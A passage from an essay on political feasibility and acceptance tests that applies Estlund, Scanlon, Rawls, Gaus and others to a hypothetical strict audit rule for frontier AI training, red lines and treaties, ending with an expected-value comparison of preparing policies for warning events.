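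Stemplowska and Estlund agree that a person whom no reward could persuade to commit murder is still able to do it. Stemplowska therefore adds a clause to her account for people who refuse on moral grounds. They count as able to do something if an incentive would have persuaded them had they not thought it wrong. A chief executive who rejected every offer because delay would hold back medical advances would therefore still count as able to comply. Estlund objects that people can be just as resolute for non-moral reasons, as he is in refusing to do the chicken dance. He admits that his own account also needs exceptions, and compares both accounts to the definition of a compass as a device that points north, which holds except near magnetic rocks and the like. The two accounts will seldom disagree about companies, since a large enough incentive would overcome most commercial refusals.

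Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, gives unwillingness more weight. On his account, an outcome is feasible only if people could bring it about with resources they have or could acquire, and he counts motivation as a resource alongside money, technology and institutional capacity. All the resources must be available together, and people might be able to obtain each one separately but not all of them, because obtaining one can use up another. The strict rule needs trained auditors, a competent agency and political support. A government that used up most of its political support overcoming the companies' opposition might have too little left to set up the agency.

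But people can also use one resource to build up another, for instance by changing institutions to encourage better motives. On Wiens's account, a company's refusal therefore makes the strict rule infeasible only if nobody could do anything to overcome it. That is hard to establish, and Wiens doubts that anyone can estimate the limits of feasibility with confidence, especially beyond the medium term. His account counts unwillingness as a constraint, but it would make a poor filter because nobody could be sure which proposals failed the test.

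In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood argues that we use the idea of feasibility to pick out which actions it makes sense to deliberate about. He thinks "ought implies can" misses this. Nobody has a duty to give all their money to Oxfam, but it makes sense to deliberate about doing so, whereas it makes no sense to deliberate about doing something infeasible. On this view, the strict rule is feasible for a company if its board can sensibly consider adopting it. A board that says it would never agree could still change its mind, so its refusal doesn't show that it cannot consider the question.

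A board that truly could not bring itself to agree is a harder case. According to Estlund, Southwood thinks that an "ought" addressed to someone deciding what to do no longer applies in that situation. Others could still criticize the board, however. In his survey of the subject, Southwood suggests that feasibility limits the claims people can use in deciding what to do, but not the claims they can use in holding one another to account.

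Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, argues that these accounts are compatible because people use feasibility judgements for several purposes. One is to settle what is worth deliberating about, as Southwood says. Another is to allocate blame, for which Estlund's and Stemplowska's accounts are useful. People also use these judgements to predict what will happen and to compare a proposal with similar ones that have succeeded elsewhere.

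Carey imagines campaigners who want to abolish capital punishment. They have good reason to think that appealing to human dignity will not persuade enough voters but that appealing to the cost of executions will. The voters could vote for abolition out of respect for human dignity, and the campaigners may blame them for not doing so. But the campaigners cannot make them do it and would be irresponsible to plan as if they could. A company that refuses the strict rule likewise cannot use its refusal as an excuse, though everyone else has to plan around it. A legislator is in a similar position to the voters and cannot excuse voting against the rule by saying that the legislature will never pass it.

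The objection to Carey is that using "feasible" for several purposes invites confusion. He replies that anyone who kept the word for one purpose would still have to distinguish the others, which seems right. His account also explains how a company and its critics can misunderstand each other when one is making a prediction and the other is assigning blame. He adds that overly pessimistic predictions can do harm, because a cautious choice now may rule out better ones later.

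An easier option is not always the better one, and the ease of adopting the mild rule counts in its favour only if the rule would do some good. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith have proposed that an action's greater feasibility is itself a reason to choose it. Against this, Southwood asks whether a dictator would have a reason to prefer the slightly more feasible of two equally horrendous genocides. Carey suggests, more modestly, that feasibility adds weight to an option only when the other moral considerations are already in place.

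### Adopting a rule that companies will break

The reviewer who never finishes on time is Professor Procrastinate, a character Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in 1986. He has a duty to accept an editor's request and write the review, but he knows that if he accepts he will finish very late, if at all. Estlund thinks he should therefore decline, so that the editor can find someone else, but that he still has the duty to accept and write, and breaches it by not writing. On Estlund's view, a duty to do two things together does not imply a duty to do one of them alone, though he notes that philosophers dispute this.

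Estlund calls a requirement concessive if it takes some expected wrongdoing as given. The professor's duty to decline is concessive because it arises only from his expected failure to write, while his duty to accept and write is not concessive. Similarly, Estlund argues that a society may have a duty to build an institution and comply with it, but that building it may be wrong if people will not comply.

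The strict rule could be an institution of this kind. Suppose that developers ought to have the rule and obey it, but half of them would evade it by splitting large training runs into smaller ones or moving them abroad. The companies that obeyed would fall behind, and the public might relax, believing that auditors were watching. Adopting the rule could then do more harm than good, although the companies that broke it would still be at fault.

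A rule that is sometimes broken can still be better than no rule. The professor's unwritten review is worthless, but audits of half the large training runs could still prevent an accident in that half. Rules differ in how much they depend on full compliance. A limit that would protect the public only if every developer observed it resembles the professor's review much more than a requirement to report incidents does, because each incident report is useful by itself.

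The professor's habits are also fixed in the story, but a legislature can influence compliance through inspections and penalties. A forecast that companies will evade the rule is therefore incomplete unless it accounts for the enforcement the rule includes. Companies can also influence their own compliance. Carey observes that people who expect their resolve to weaken have a reason to make giving in harder. Similarly, a company that doubts whether it would keep a promise to stop has a reason to let an outside auditor stop it.

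### Two developers in a race

Estlund's most puzzling case concerns two doctors, Slice and Patch. A patient will die without surgery, which requires Slice to cut and Patch to stitch. Cutting without stitching would make his death agonising. Each doctor plans to play golf, and neither would do her part even if the other did hers. Slice is right not to cut, since nobody will stitch, and Patch cannot stitch without an incision. Yet the patient dies when the doctors could have saved him together, and many people feel that they wronged him.

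Suppose two developers are each training systems that they cannot show to be safe, and each could stop. If only one stops, it loses ground and the public may be no safer. Each can therefore cite the other's conduct as a reason to continue, and what each says about the other may be true. But if stopping together would remove a serious danger to other people, it is still wrong that neither stops.

It is hard to say who is at fault. If every wrong involves someone's failure to do their duty, and neither doctor failed in hers, then nobody wronged the patient. Estlund's solution is a "plural requirement", which applies to the doctors together without being a duty of either one. Under this requirement, Patch must stitch if Slice cuts, Slice must cut if Patch stitches, and it ought to be the case that both do their parts. Many people will find it odd that there can be a wrong without a wrongdoer.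 We have less need to accept this in the case of developers, because they have more options than going ahead or stopping alone. Each could offer to stop if the other did, or ask governments to impose the limit on both, and a developer that does neither can be individually at fault.

Stemplowska doubts that the doctors are even able to save the patient. As Estlund reports it, she compares them to two strangers in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons, who can save a life only by pressing the same number. They cannot communicate, so they could succeed only by luck. Estlund replies that each doctor, unlike the strangers, knows exactly what her part is. Developers resemble the doctors if stopping means staying below an agreed amount of computation. They are more like the strangers if it means slowing down to a "responsible" pace that nobody has defined. One benefit of a precise rule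 is that each developer can know what it has to do.

Cutting without stitching is also clearly worse than doing nothing, whereas the effect of a developer stopping alone is uncertain. It might do some good by slowing the race, or some harm by leaving the lead to a more reckless rival. A rival's conduct is therefore a weaker excuse for a developer than the other doctor's conduct is for Slice.

Each doctor would also play golf whatever the other did, while many developers say they would stop if their rivals did. Wiens notes that even well-meaning agents may lack the motivation to cooperate when the stakes are high and they can't be sure that others will. He suggests that this happened to international economic cooperation between the world wars. An agreement with reliable inspections would remove that obstacle for a sincere developer, but it would make no difference to one that, like Slice,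 would carry on regardless. A developer's response to a credible offer to stop together would be the best evidence of which kind it is.

### Critics who want theory to guide action

Some philosophers think Estlund's approach is of little use. Hall (2016), in *Skepticism about unconstrained utopianism*, criticises theorists who begin by asking how morally perfect people would live. G. A. Cohen imagined an ideal camping trip on which everyone shares, and concluded that socialism is best. Jason Brennan reached the opposite conclusion, that capitalism is best, by imagining a village of morally perfect cartoon characters who own property and trade. Hall argues that we learn little from such exercises about how to live in general, and that a theory that assumes away central facts of politics is no guide to living in a political society.

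Estlund can reply that he is claiming people ought to be good, not assuming that they are. On his view, a society falls short of justice partly because they are not. But Hall's criticism does matter for the strict rule. Perfectly conscientious developers would audit themselves honestly, so the mild rule might be enough for them. The reason to have outside auditors is that companies may cut corners. The strict rule is therefore already concessive, and its supporters cannot defend it without discussing how companies behave.

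Other critics, whom Estlund answers in his 2020 replies, hold that justice itself depends partly on what people might willingly do. He objects that if justice only meant doing the best we can given how people behave, a society full of vicious and intractable racism would have just institutions as long as they were the best ones for coping with it. Similarly, the mild rule may be the best that anyone can get from AI companies determined to resist outsiders, but that would not make the companies' resistance acceptable.

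Frazer, in *Utopophobia as a Vocation*, objects on grounds of professional ethics. He begins with Cicero's view that a decent citizen would abandon even the noblest research if the country were in danger. Modern scholars can usually stay in the library during a fire because other people have trained as firefighters. But political theorists' own job is to help their fellow citizens think about political choices, and a profession that produced only useless theories would fail at that job even if the theories were true. Estlund compares such theories to pure mathematics, which people value without expecting it to be useful. Frazer replies that work can have some value and still have a weaker claim on scarce time and public money than other work.

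Frazer seems right about researchers who accept funding to reduce the risks of AI, and his point is most pressing for those who expect a catastrophe soon. By his argument, they can still work on rules that cannot pass now. He accepts that utopian work may prove useful later, as basic research in the sciences often does. He objects to a profession in which everyone works on ideals, so some researchers can develop the strict rule while others draft milder ones.

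### Judging a company and drafting a law

In *On the Messy “Utopophobia vs Factophobia” Controversy*, Valentini argues that, extremes aside, how realistic a theory should be depends on the question it addresses. Whether a company is to blame for refusing the strict rule is a different question from whether a legislature should enact it.

The company's refusal alone does not excuse it. It needs a better defence, such as that it is unable to comply, that complying would be a greater burden than anyone could fairly ask it to bear, or that complying when others don't would achieve nothing. If it is unable to comply, we should ask why. A company might, for example, have borrowed so heavily against its next model that a pause would now bankrupt it. Estlund doubts that people still have a duty to do what they have made impossible for themselves. Carey points out that we can still blame them because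 they could have acted differently earlier, and on that view the company is at fault for borrowing so heavily.

Estlund's argument removes one objection to the claim that the company has a duty to follow the strict rule, but none of this proves that the company has that duty. The case for the duty has to come from elsewhere, for instance from what the people at risk could reasonably reject.

Someone drafting a law has to take the refusal into account, because enacting a rule doesn't ensure that companies will comply with it. The drafter needs to estimate how many companies would obey under a given level of enforcement, and whether the rule would still do good if only that many did. If it would do good only when every major developer obeyed, the drafter could make it conditional, so that each country's limit takes effect once the other's does. This clause would make the "if" parts of Estlund's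 plural requirement legally binding. It would not cover the remaining part, because both countries would still be complying with the clause if neither adopted a limit.

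## Whose acceptance a rule needs

A company's refusal doesn't free it from a duty to follow the strict rule, but someone still has to show that the duty exists. Many philosophers would ask whether the people affected could accept the rule, while international lawyers ask whether states have in fact accepted it. The main acceptance tests differ in whose acceptance they require and what counts as acceptance, and some give a company's refusal no weight. Someone who confuses these tests could easily conclude, wrongly, that a rule must be dropped if an important company or government refuses it.

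### Principles no one could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known test in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. His theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of general principles that no one could reasonably reject, assuming everyone is well informed, free from pressure and looking for agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* stresses that the test concerns what people could reasonably reject, whether or not they do. Causing gratuitous suffering would be wrong even if nobody objected.

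To apply the test, we compare the burden a principle puts on each person with the burdens that the alternatives would put on others. I cannot reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else more than the principle burdens me. Each objection must come from a single person, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one large one. Objections must also be general. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) explains that people object on their own behalf, but in terms of how the principle would affect anyone in their position.

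We have to restate a company's objection to the strict rule as the objections of the people behind it, because a company has no life that can go badly. An investor might lose savings, an engineer might lose a job, and a founder might see years of work stall. People exposed to a dangerous training run might lose their lives. If the danger is substantial and auditors can detect it, the investor, engineer and founder cannot reasonably reject the rule over their own losses.

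Developers might do better to complain of unfairness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lawn survives as long as no more than a tenth of the people walk on it. Someone could reasonably reject a rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk there, even if the alternative is that nobody does. Similarly, a developer could reject a version of the strict rule that exempted a rival with friends in government. It could not so easily complain that an American law left out Chinese developers, because Congress's inability to regulate them is a good reason to leave them out. Smaller rivals that struggled to afford quarterly audits could reasonably ask for help with the cost, but not for an exemption if their systems were just as dangerous.

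### Patients and people exposed to the risk

People who would gain from faster progress have a more serious objection, since some of them may die waiting for a cure. Suppose the strict rule would lower everyone's chance of dying in an AI disaster by 2 percentage points, but would delay a treatment and so raise certain patients' chance of dying by 30 points. Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. Beforehand, each patient has a much stronger complaint against the rule than anyone else has against going without it. The rule would protect billions of people, but that makes no difference because contractualists do not add complaints together. Afterwards, someone killed in a disaster has lost about as much as a patient who died waiting. Some contractualists would settle such a tie by counting the people on each side, which would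 favour the rule if the disaster killed more people than the delay did.

Scanlon at first preferred to judge afterwards, but he and most other contractualists now judge beforehand or combine the two. Judging beforehand can give strange results. Suppose 100 people are working in a field with a hidden mine that is certain to injure one of them. Only one outsider can disarm it, and she will catch pneumonia if she does. The injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia, but each worker has only a 1 per cent chance of injury, so each worker's complaint is a tenth as strong as hers. She could therefore refuse to disarm the mine, which seems wrong. The patients are in a similar position, but they could lose far more.

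The patients' objection is also a reason to look for other versions of the rule. If the rule could exempt specialised medical systems and still protect the public nearly as well, the patients could reasonably reject the version without the exemption. If only the most general systems could find the cure, exempting them would defeat the rule's purpose, and contractualists would have to decide when to compare the complaints.

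Many of the people exposed to the risk will never use frontier AI. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk from superintelligence. They argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits too. This would answer the complaint that she bears the risk for nothing, but some people would not want the benefits. Contractualists discuss the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and lives under a flight path. They can tell him that he gains from living in a society where people are free to pursue their own goals, even when this puts others at a small risk. That answer seems fair when the risk is from falling aircraft parts, but it is a poor answer about superintelligence if the chance of extinction is anywhere near the 10 per cent that many experts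 give.

Contractualism has more trouble with future generations. If everyone dies, no future person will exist to object, so the theory may give us no duty to them to prevent extinction. Supporters of the strict rule who care mainly about future generations would need a different theory, although people alive now have a serious enough complaint to support the rule.

### Rawls on agreements that last

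In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. They must choose in good faith, so they cannot agree to principles they would be unable to keep if they ended up in the worst position. Rawls called the difficulty of keeping such principles the strains of commitment. This idea comes closer to a feasibility test than anything in Scanlon, but it concerns what people could bring themselves to live with, not a company's commercial reluctance. A patient asked to die so that everyone else can be slightly safer might well be unable to accept that, whereas someone who turned out to run an AI company could obey a limit on training and still have a good life.

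Rawls later asked how people with different religions and philosophies could share a constitution. As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises his view, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and officials must justify their use of that power in terms all citizens can follow. He hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which each group supports the same political principles for its own moral reasons, rather than a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. A voluntary accord among AI companies would be such a truce if its members meant to leave as soon as one of them was far enough ahead.

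Rawls had constitutions and basic justice in mind, so he might not have applied the test to the strict rule. If we do apply it, differences in values are not much of an obstacle, because almost every religion and philosophy gives people a reason to prevent mass death. The evidence is a bigger obstacle, because Rawls allowed public argument to rely on science only where it is uncontroversial, and forecasts of AI catastrophe are very controversial. A government could rely less on forecasts by citing what auditors had found in a particular system, but it would have to publish enough for other people to judge the findings.

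*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses a similar standard to grade AI governance. An arrangement gets the top grade for legitimacy if a legislature has authorised it after proper deliberation and reasonable people with different outlooks could accept the reasons for it. Secret criteria and delegation to unelected bodies lower the grade, so the strict rule would score lower if its auditors kept their methods secret. The mild rule would probably do worse, because the company's own team decides what counts as dangerous.

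### Gaus and Hooker

Gerald Gaus proposed a more demanding standard in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). In his view, a rule has authority over people only if each of them has sufficient reason, judged by their own values, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. Their reasons can differ, and depend on what each person would conclude after a respectable amount of thought, even without full information.

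Suppose some citizens have thought carefully about AI and concluded that the danger is imaginary and that delay will lead to deaths. They would rather have no rule than the strict rule, so the strict rule fails. They might prefer the mild rule to no rule, since it imposes little burden and may catch ordinary faults, so it could pass. So the citizens who least want regulation set the limit on how strong it can be. Gaus accepted something like this, and argued in 2010 that public justification tends to favour limited government.

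The problem with this test is that, without a rule, developers go on exposing other people to a risk they never agreed to, and those people could also ask for a justification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that standards for AI should be justifiable to everyone with a stake in them, but adds that disagreement does little harm when a system hardly affects outsiders, because each group can use the system it prefers. Gaus's default of having no rule makes sense for that kind of system, but much less sense for a training run that could endanger everyone.

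In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker assumes that a moral code is accepted and judges it by its expected consequences. On his test, an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best expected consequences if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. He suggests 90 per cent as the threshold and gives some priority to the worst off. The time and effort needed to teach the code count against it. But because the test concerns new generations, the reluctance of people who already hold other views does not count, so the present opinions of AI executives are irrelevant.

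Hooker was writing about moral codes, but we can apply his question to the strict rule by imagining that nearly everyone grew up believing it wrong to train a powerful system without strong evidence of safety. If the danger is real, that shared belief would probably do a lot of good. The mild rule might fail the same test even if every company signed it tomorrow, because a weak rule might achieve little even when generally accepted.

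With a 90 per cent threshold, the tenth of humanity that rejects the code could include the head of the one company that builds a dangerous system, so a good code would need rules for inspecting and stopping people who reject it. Critics of theories like Hooker's object that following ideal rules could be disastrous when others don't. He answers that the best code would include a duty to prevent disasters, which would override most of its other rules. A developer might use this duty to justify continuing to compete with a more reckless rival, but the developer would need good evidence about the rival and about its own safety.

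### The consent of states

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty binds only the states that have actually consented to it. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls an immediate freeze on developing superintelligence the safest choice in the abstract, but only if the freeze is permanent and universal. One capable state could therefore defeat such a freeze by declining to sign.

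Some rules of international law do not depend on each state's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues mention *jus cogens*, the small set of norms that no state may set aside, including the bans on slavery, torture and genocide. No comparable norm covers AI training, and a rule that almost every state supported might still not have the support of China and the United States, the two that matter most. Bostrom and colleagues note that almost all states have ratified the main human rights covenants, but China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

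The philosopher Allen Buchanan criticised the idea that state consent settles whether international law is morally legitimate, most fully in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004). He argued that many governments do not represent their people, so their consent reflects only what a ruling group wants, and that weak states often sign because refusing would harm them too much. Defenders of the consent requirement say that it protects weak states from having rules forced on them. That makes consent a useful safeguard, but it does not show that legitimacy comes from consent.

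If an unrepresentative government's signature has little moral weight, its refusal presumably has little too. In 2006 Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for global institutions that requires the continuing consent of democratic states and, among other conditions, respect for basic human rights. A treaty containing the strict rule could perhaps meet this standard without China, but it would not bind China or open Chinese data centres to inspectors. So even if Buchanan is right about the moral weight of consent, treaty drafters have to treat consent as a filter on who will be bound. Under domestic law, by contrast, a legislature can bind a company that has refused.

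### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on values

Philosophers are unlikely to settle soon which acceptance test is right, and some writers on AI policy have looked for ways to proceed without an answer. Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change what people want from policy, whatever they wanted before. They propose a fairly simple function, which holds across many ideologies, that converts the emphasis someone now gives an aim such as economic equality into the emphasis they should give it in the new circumstances. They call this a "vector field" because it gives every starting position a direction in which to move. For example, nearly everyone should give more weight to AI safety than to safety in ordinary policy, because superintelligence could destroy humanity. They should also give more weight to speed, because people alive now could gain enormously,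 perhaps including much longer lives.

A direction must also meet a universalizability condition, which excludes changes that nobody would want if everyone made them. If new circumstances gave A and B more reason to harm each other, the pattern would be general, but nobody would welcome the advice to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other". Advice to every government to try harder to win the AI race may fail the condition for the same reason. The condition does not exclude a policy merely because someone refuses it.

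The strict rule increases safety but reduces speed, and the method does not determine which should take priority. Suppose a developer gives speed a weight of 9 and safety a weight of 1, while a campaigner does the reverse. If both add 3 to safety, they move in the same direction, but the developer still gives speed more weight and still opposes the rule. Bostrom and colleagues aim to be neutral among the values and interests of influential actors, so their case for giving the girl in Azerbaijan a share of the benefits applies only to the extent that those actors care about fairness.

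In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) address a dispute between researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more advanced AI. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. They think such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is hard to resolve, and they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a past success. For AI, they suggest agreements on military uses, disinformation and how to publish research that others could misuse.

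Outside audits look like a good candidate for such an agreement, because one researcher might want auditors to look for discrimination while another might want them to look for dangerous capabilities. The strict rule's limit on training runs is less useful to people who worry mainly about discrimination, so the agreement might include audits but leave out the power to stop training, the part companies like least.

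Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their approach. An agreement may break down when AI changes, because nobody has settled how far it extends. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. If the drafting is careless, people may agree only that developers should be "responsible" when they needed a certification scheme with named tests. Stix and Maas compare their idea to Rawls's overlapping consensus, but Rawls wanted each group to have moral reasons for supporting the shared principles. An agreement reached for convenience might last only as long as it suits each side.

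### Why red lines seem easier to accept

Some campaigners, including those behind the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, seek agreement on what AI must never do. A red line flatly prohibits a use or behaviour of AI that almost everyone already rejects, such as helping terrorists make a biological weapon. People who disagree about how much good AI will do can still agree on such a prohibition, and a company that objected would have to explain why it wanted the freedom to do what the rule forbids. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* says that a good red line is clear, forbids something obviously unacceptable, and applies everywhere and at all times. Its examples include bans on AI systems that copy themselves or break into computers.

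But people can agree that something is terrible and still disagree about a rule against it. According to the World Economic Forum article, some of its examples do not fully meet its own criteria. Whether a system has given useful advice on a weapon depends on what the user already knows, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports on a meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries in December 2025. Several proposed red lines won notable support, but none had full consensus. Participants pointed out that AI systems already help improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. They also thought a universal limit would need the United States and China to coordinate. Most preferred to build on existing laws and coalitions instead of waiting for an ambitious treaty.

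The demand for proof creates more disagreement. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says developers should have to show in advance that their systems will not cross a red line. It acknowledges that developers of current language models probably cannot do this, but argues that the level of safety should depend on what humanity needs to protect itself, not on what developers can manage, and that nuclear regulators already work this way. This is a good reply to a company that finds the standard inconvenient, but the requirement, like the strict rule, could amount to a ban, here on most current language models. A developer could sincerely accept the red line and still reject the demand for proof, so a prohibition that almost everyone initially agreed on could become as contested as the strict rule.

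Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, also prefers a few prohibitions to a general halt. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, he says that a moratorium on frontier AI would be sensible, but that arguing for one without a theory of how to achieve it amounts to "a wish". He thinks some prohibitions are more achievable, including one on exporting AI systems for mass surveillance. Yet he reports that Chinese surveillance technology was in use in dozens of countries by 2019. The governments that bought it evidently found it acceptable, whatever their citizens thought. Supporters of a red line who say that nearly everyone rejects a practice should therefore specify whether they mean people or governments.

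### Vetoes and speaking for other people

If a rule needs actual acceptance, anyone in a position to refuse can veto it. A leading AI company can stay out of an agreement, and a great power can decline to sign a treaty, but the girl in Azerbaijan has no comparable way to refuse. Parties can also make their refusal more harmful to others. Experts at the Future Society meeting expected companies to lobby against red lines and to threaten to withdraw their services from countries that adopted them.

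Still, there is a case for asking people what they accept. Companies and states know things about their own circumstances that theorists don't, and a refusal can reveal a drawback that nobody had noticed. Requiring consent also protects people from reformers who are too sure of themselves. This protection could weaken as AI improves. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, and suggest that people's consent might then count only if they had a qualified AI adviser of their own.

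Hypothetical tests remove the veto, but someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and in practice the theorist usually does. A supporter of the strict rule can declare, without asking any patients, that they could not reasonably reject it. Thomas Nagel has argued that there may be no principle of aid that everyone must accept, because the rich and the very poor can each reasonably reject what the other needs. Patients and people who fear extinction could be in the same position. Critics also suspect that the test is circular, since someone who already thinks a rule is wrong will call objections to it reasonable. Contractualists reply that an objection must describe what the rule would do to a particular person, and that we learn what is wrong only by comparing such objections. This answers the charge of circularity well, but people will still disagree about the comparisons.

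One improvement would be to let people state their own objections and have someone independent weigh them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats power as legitimate when the people subject to it judge that it is rightfully held, and recommends giving public reasons for decisions and a real opportunity to contest them. A regulator considering the strict rule could hold hearings for developers, patients and people worried about accidents, and publish its reasons. A company could use the hearing to show how the rule would burden its staff and investors, but it could not block the rule by refusing to accept it. However, one country's hearings would leave out most of the people exposed to the risk, because they live in other countries.

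## Comparing rules when the chance of acceptance is uncertain

A company's refusal may carry no moral weight and still make a rule less likely to be adopted. People choosing which rules to work on have to decide how much a low chance of adoption should count, and a simple calculation comparing the mild rule and the strict rule can help. Its numbers are hypothetical and serve only to show which estimates the answer depends on.

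### Two rules and a cutoff

Suppose the mild rule would do 10 units of good once in force and has a 60 per cent chance of adoption, while the strict rule would do 100 units and has a 5 per cent chance. Multiplying the good by the chance gives an expected value of 6 for the mild rule and 5 for the strict one.

An organisation with a cutoff of 10 per cent drops the strict rule. If it can work on only one rule, that is the right choice, but by a small margin, because the strict rule would be as good as the other if its chance of acceptance were 6 per cent. If the organisation can work on both, dropping the strict rule loses 5 of the 11 units available.

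A filter saves work. Suppose the organisation has 20 proposals below the cutoff, and studying each one takes staff time that could have produced 1 unit of good elsewhere. If one proposal resembles the strict rule and the other 19 are worthless, studying them all gives up 20 units to gain 5. The organisation would do better still to quickly assess usefulness first, and set aside only the proposals that are unlikely to pass and would do little good.

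### Preparing for a warning event

Suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance of a warning event, an incident short of catastrophe that changes how seriously people take a risk. If supporters have already drafted the strict rule and defended it in public, the event raises its chance of adoption to 40 per cent. If they start only after the event, the chance is just 15 per cent, and the rule cannot be adopted before the event because there is nothing to adopt.

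Present conditions have a 70 per cent chance of continuing, in which case the prepared rule has a 5 per cent chance of adoption. There is a 30 per cent chance of an event that raises this to 40 per cent. The rule's overall chance of adoption is 3.5 plus 12, or 15.5 per cent, so it is worth 15.5 units. The unprepared rule is worth 30 per cent of 15, or 4.5 units, so preparation adds 11 units, nearly twice the value of the mild rule.

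The filter now gives the wrong answer even for an organisation that can work on only one rule. If the organisation chooses the mild rule, it can expect 10.5 units of value: 6 from that rule and 4.5 from the chance that someone starts work on the strict rule afresh. If it prepares the strict rule, it can expect 15.5. (Adding the values is a simplification, since the strict rule would achieve much of what the mild rule would.) With preparation, the strict rule's overall chance of acceptance is 15.5 per cent, which is above the cutoff. The filter rejected the rule because it tested only the chance of acceptance today. The organisation may never notice the mistake, because once it has dropped the strict rule, the chance really is 4.5 per cent.

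Most of the gain comes from the gap between 40 and 15 per cent, and there is little evidence for a gap that large. The political scientist John Kingdon described brief "policy windows" in which major change becomes possible. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, says Kingdon's framework implies that groups with proposals and contacts ready in advance have the most influence, but that there is very little research on how advocates should communicate when a window opens. Chatham House cites an American draft on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of climate-warming gases, that was ready years before governments agreed the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The draft probably saved time, but it sat unused until governments changed their positions, so the case does not show that having a draft ready more than doubles the chance of agreement.

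Preparing a rule also takes more than drafting its text. Chatham House contrasts the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators already existed and new banking rules followed, with COVID-19, which killed millions of people but led to few lasting international arrangements. It recommends that dormant agreements have a fixed core, parts that governments can adapt to the crisis, and existing enforcement bodies. Supporters of the strict rule would need to decide which training runs it covers, write an audit clause that could work without the power to halt training, and find an agency able to do the work.

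Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, argues against relying on warning events at all. Safeguards may prevent the smaller harms that would have served as warnings, and near misses rarely make headlines. If an attacker uses AI to bring down a power grid, investigators may not discover AI's role until long after the public has moved on. The first big scandal might also concern deepfakes or lost jobs, and Leicht expects the first shock to shape policy more than later ones.

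For the strict rule, the 30 per cent has to be the chance that an event happens, people connect it with AI in time, and it points towards controls on training. The two choices are equally good when this combined chance is 5 per cent. If each condition has a 60 per cent chance given the ones before, the combined chance is about 22 per cent, and preparing the strict rule is still the better choice. At 30 per cent each, it is under 3 per cent, and the mild rule is better.

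### Which estimates matter most

The table shows the effect of halving each estimate while leaving the others unchanged. An organisation that can work on only one rule should prepare the strict rule if the gain from preparing is more than 6 units, the value of the mild rule.

| Estimate halved | Strict rule if prepared | Strict rule if unprepared | Gain from preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
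| Usefulness of the strict rule (100 to 50) | 7.75 | 2.25 | 5.5 |
| Chance after an event, if prepared (40% to 20%) | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Chance of an event (30% to 15%) | 10.25 | 2.25 | 8 |
| Chance after an event, if unprepared (15% to 7.5%) | 15.5 | 2.25 | 13.25 |
| Chance without an event (5% to 2.5%) | 13.75 | 4.5 | 9.25 |

The answer depends most on how useful the strict rule would be and how likely it is to be adopted after an event if supporters have prepared. It depends least on its chance of adoption without an event, which is the only estimate the filter tests. Even if that chance were zero, preparing would add 7.5 units.

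An organisation that must choose is right to use the filter if the strict rule is worth less than about 55 units, or if preparation would raise that rule's chance of acceptance after an event to less than about 23 per cent. The filter may also be right if somebody else is already doing the preparation. For example, MIRI has published a full draft treaty, so a second group drafting a similar one would probably add much less.

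### When one rule affects the other

The comparison so far assumes that the two rules have no effect on each other, but many writers think they do. One worry is that adopting the mild rule would reduce the strict rule's chance of acceptance. Each percentage point of that chance is worth 1 unit, and the mild rule is worth 10 once in force. Adopting the mild rule therefore does net harm only if it cuts the strict rule's chance by more than 10 points, from 15.5 per cent to below 5.5. If nobody has prepared the strict rule, its chance is only 4.5 per cent, so the loss could not outweigh the mild rule's benefit.

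Crowding out would do the most damage just after a warning event. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* compares AI developers to people digging for treasure in a collapsing cave. When a big rock falls, it might be a good time to turn back, but the moderates use the moment to persuade the reckless to wear helmets. If having the mild rule available halved the strict rule's chance of acceptance after an event, from 40 to 20 per cent, the loss would be 6 units, equal to the value of the mild rule.

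In an online discussion of AI policy, tlevin argues that small wins make further rules easier to win, because they are hard to reverse and leave less to ask for later. His example is the reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order on AI, which authorized a government office to collect information about frontier models. A later government could expand that office without first creating it. But President Trump rescinded the order soon after taking office, so that win was easier to reverse than tlevin assumes, though a statute would be harder to undo.

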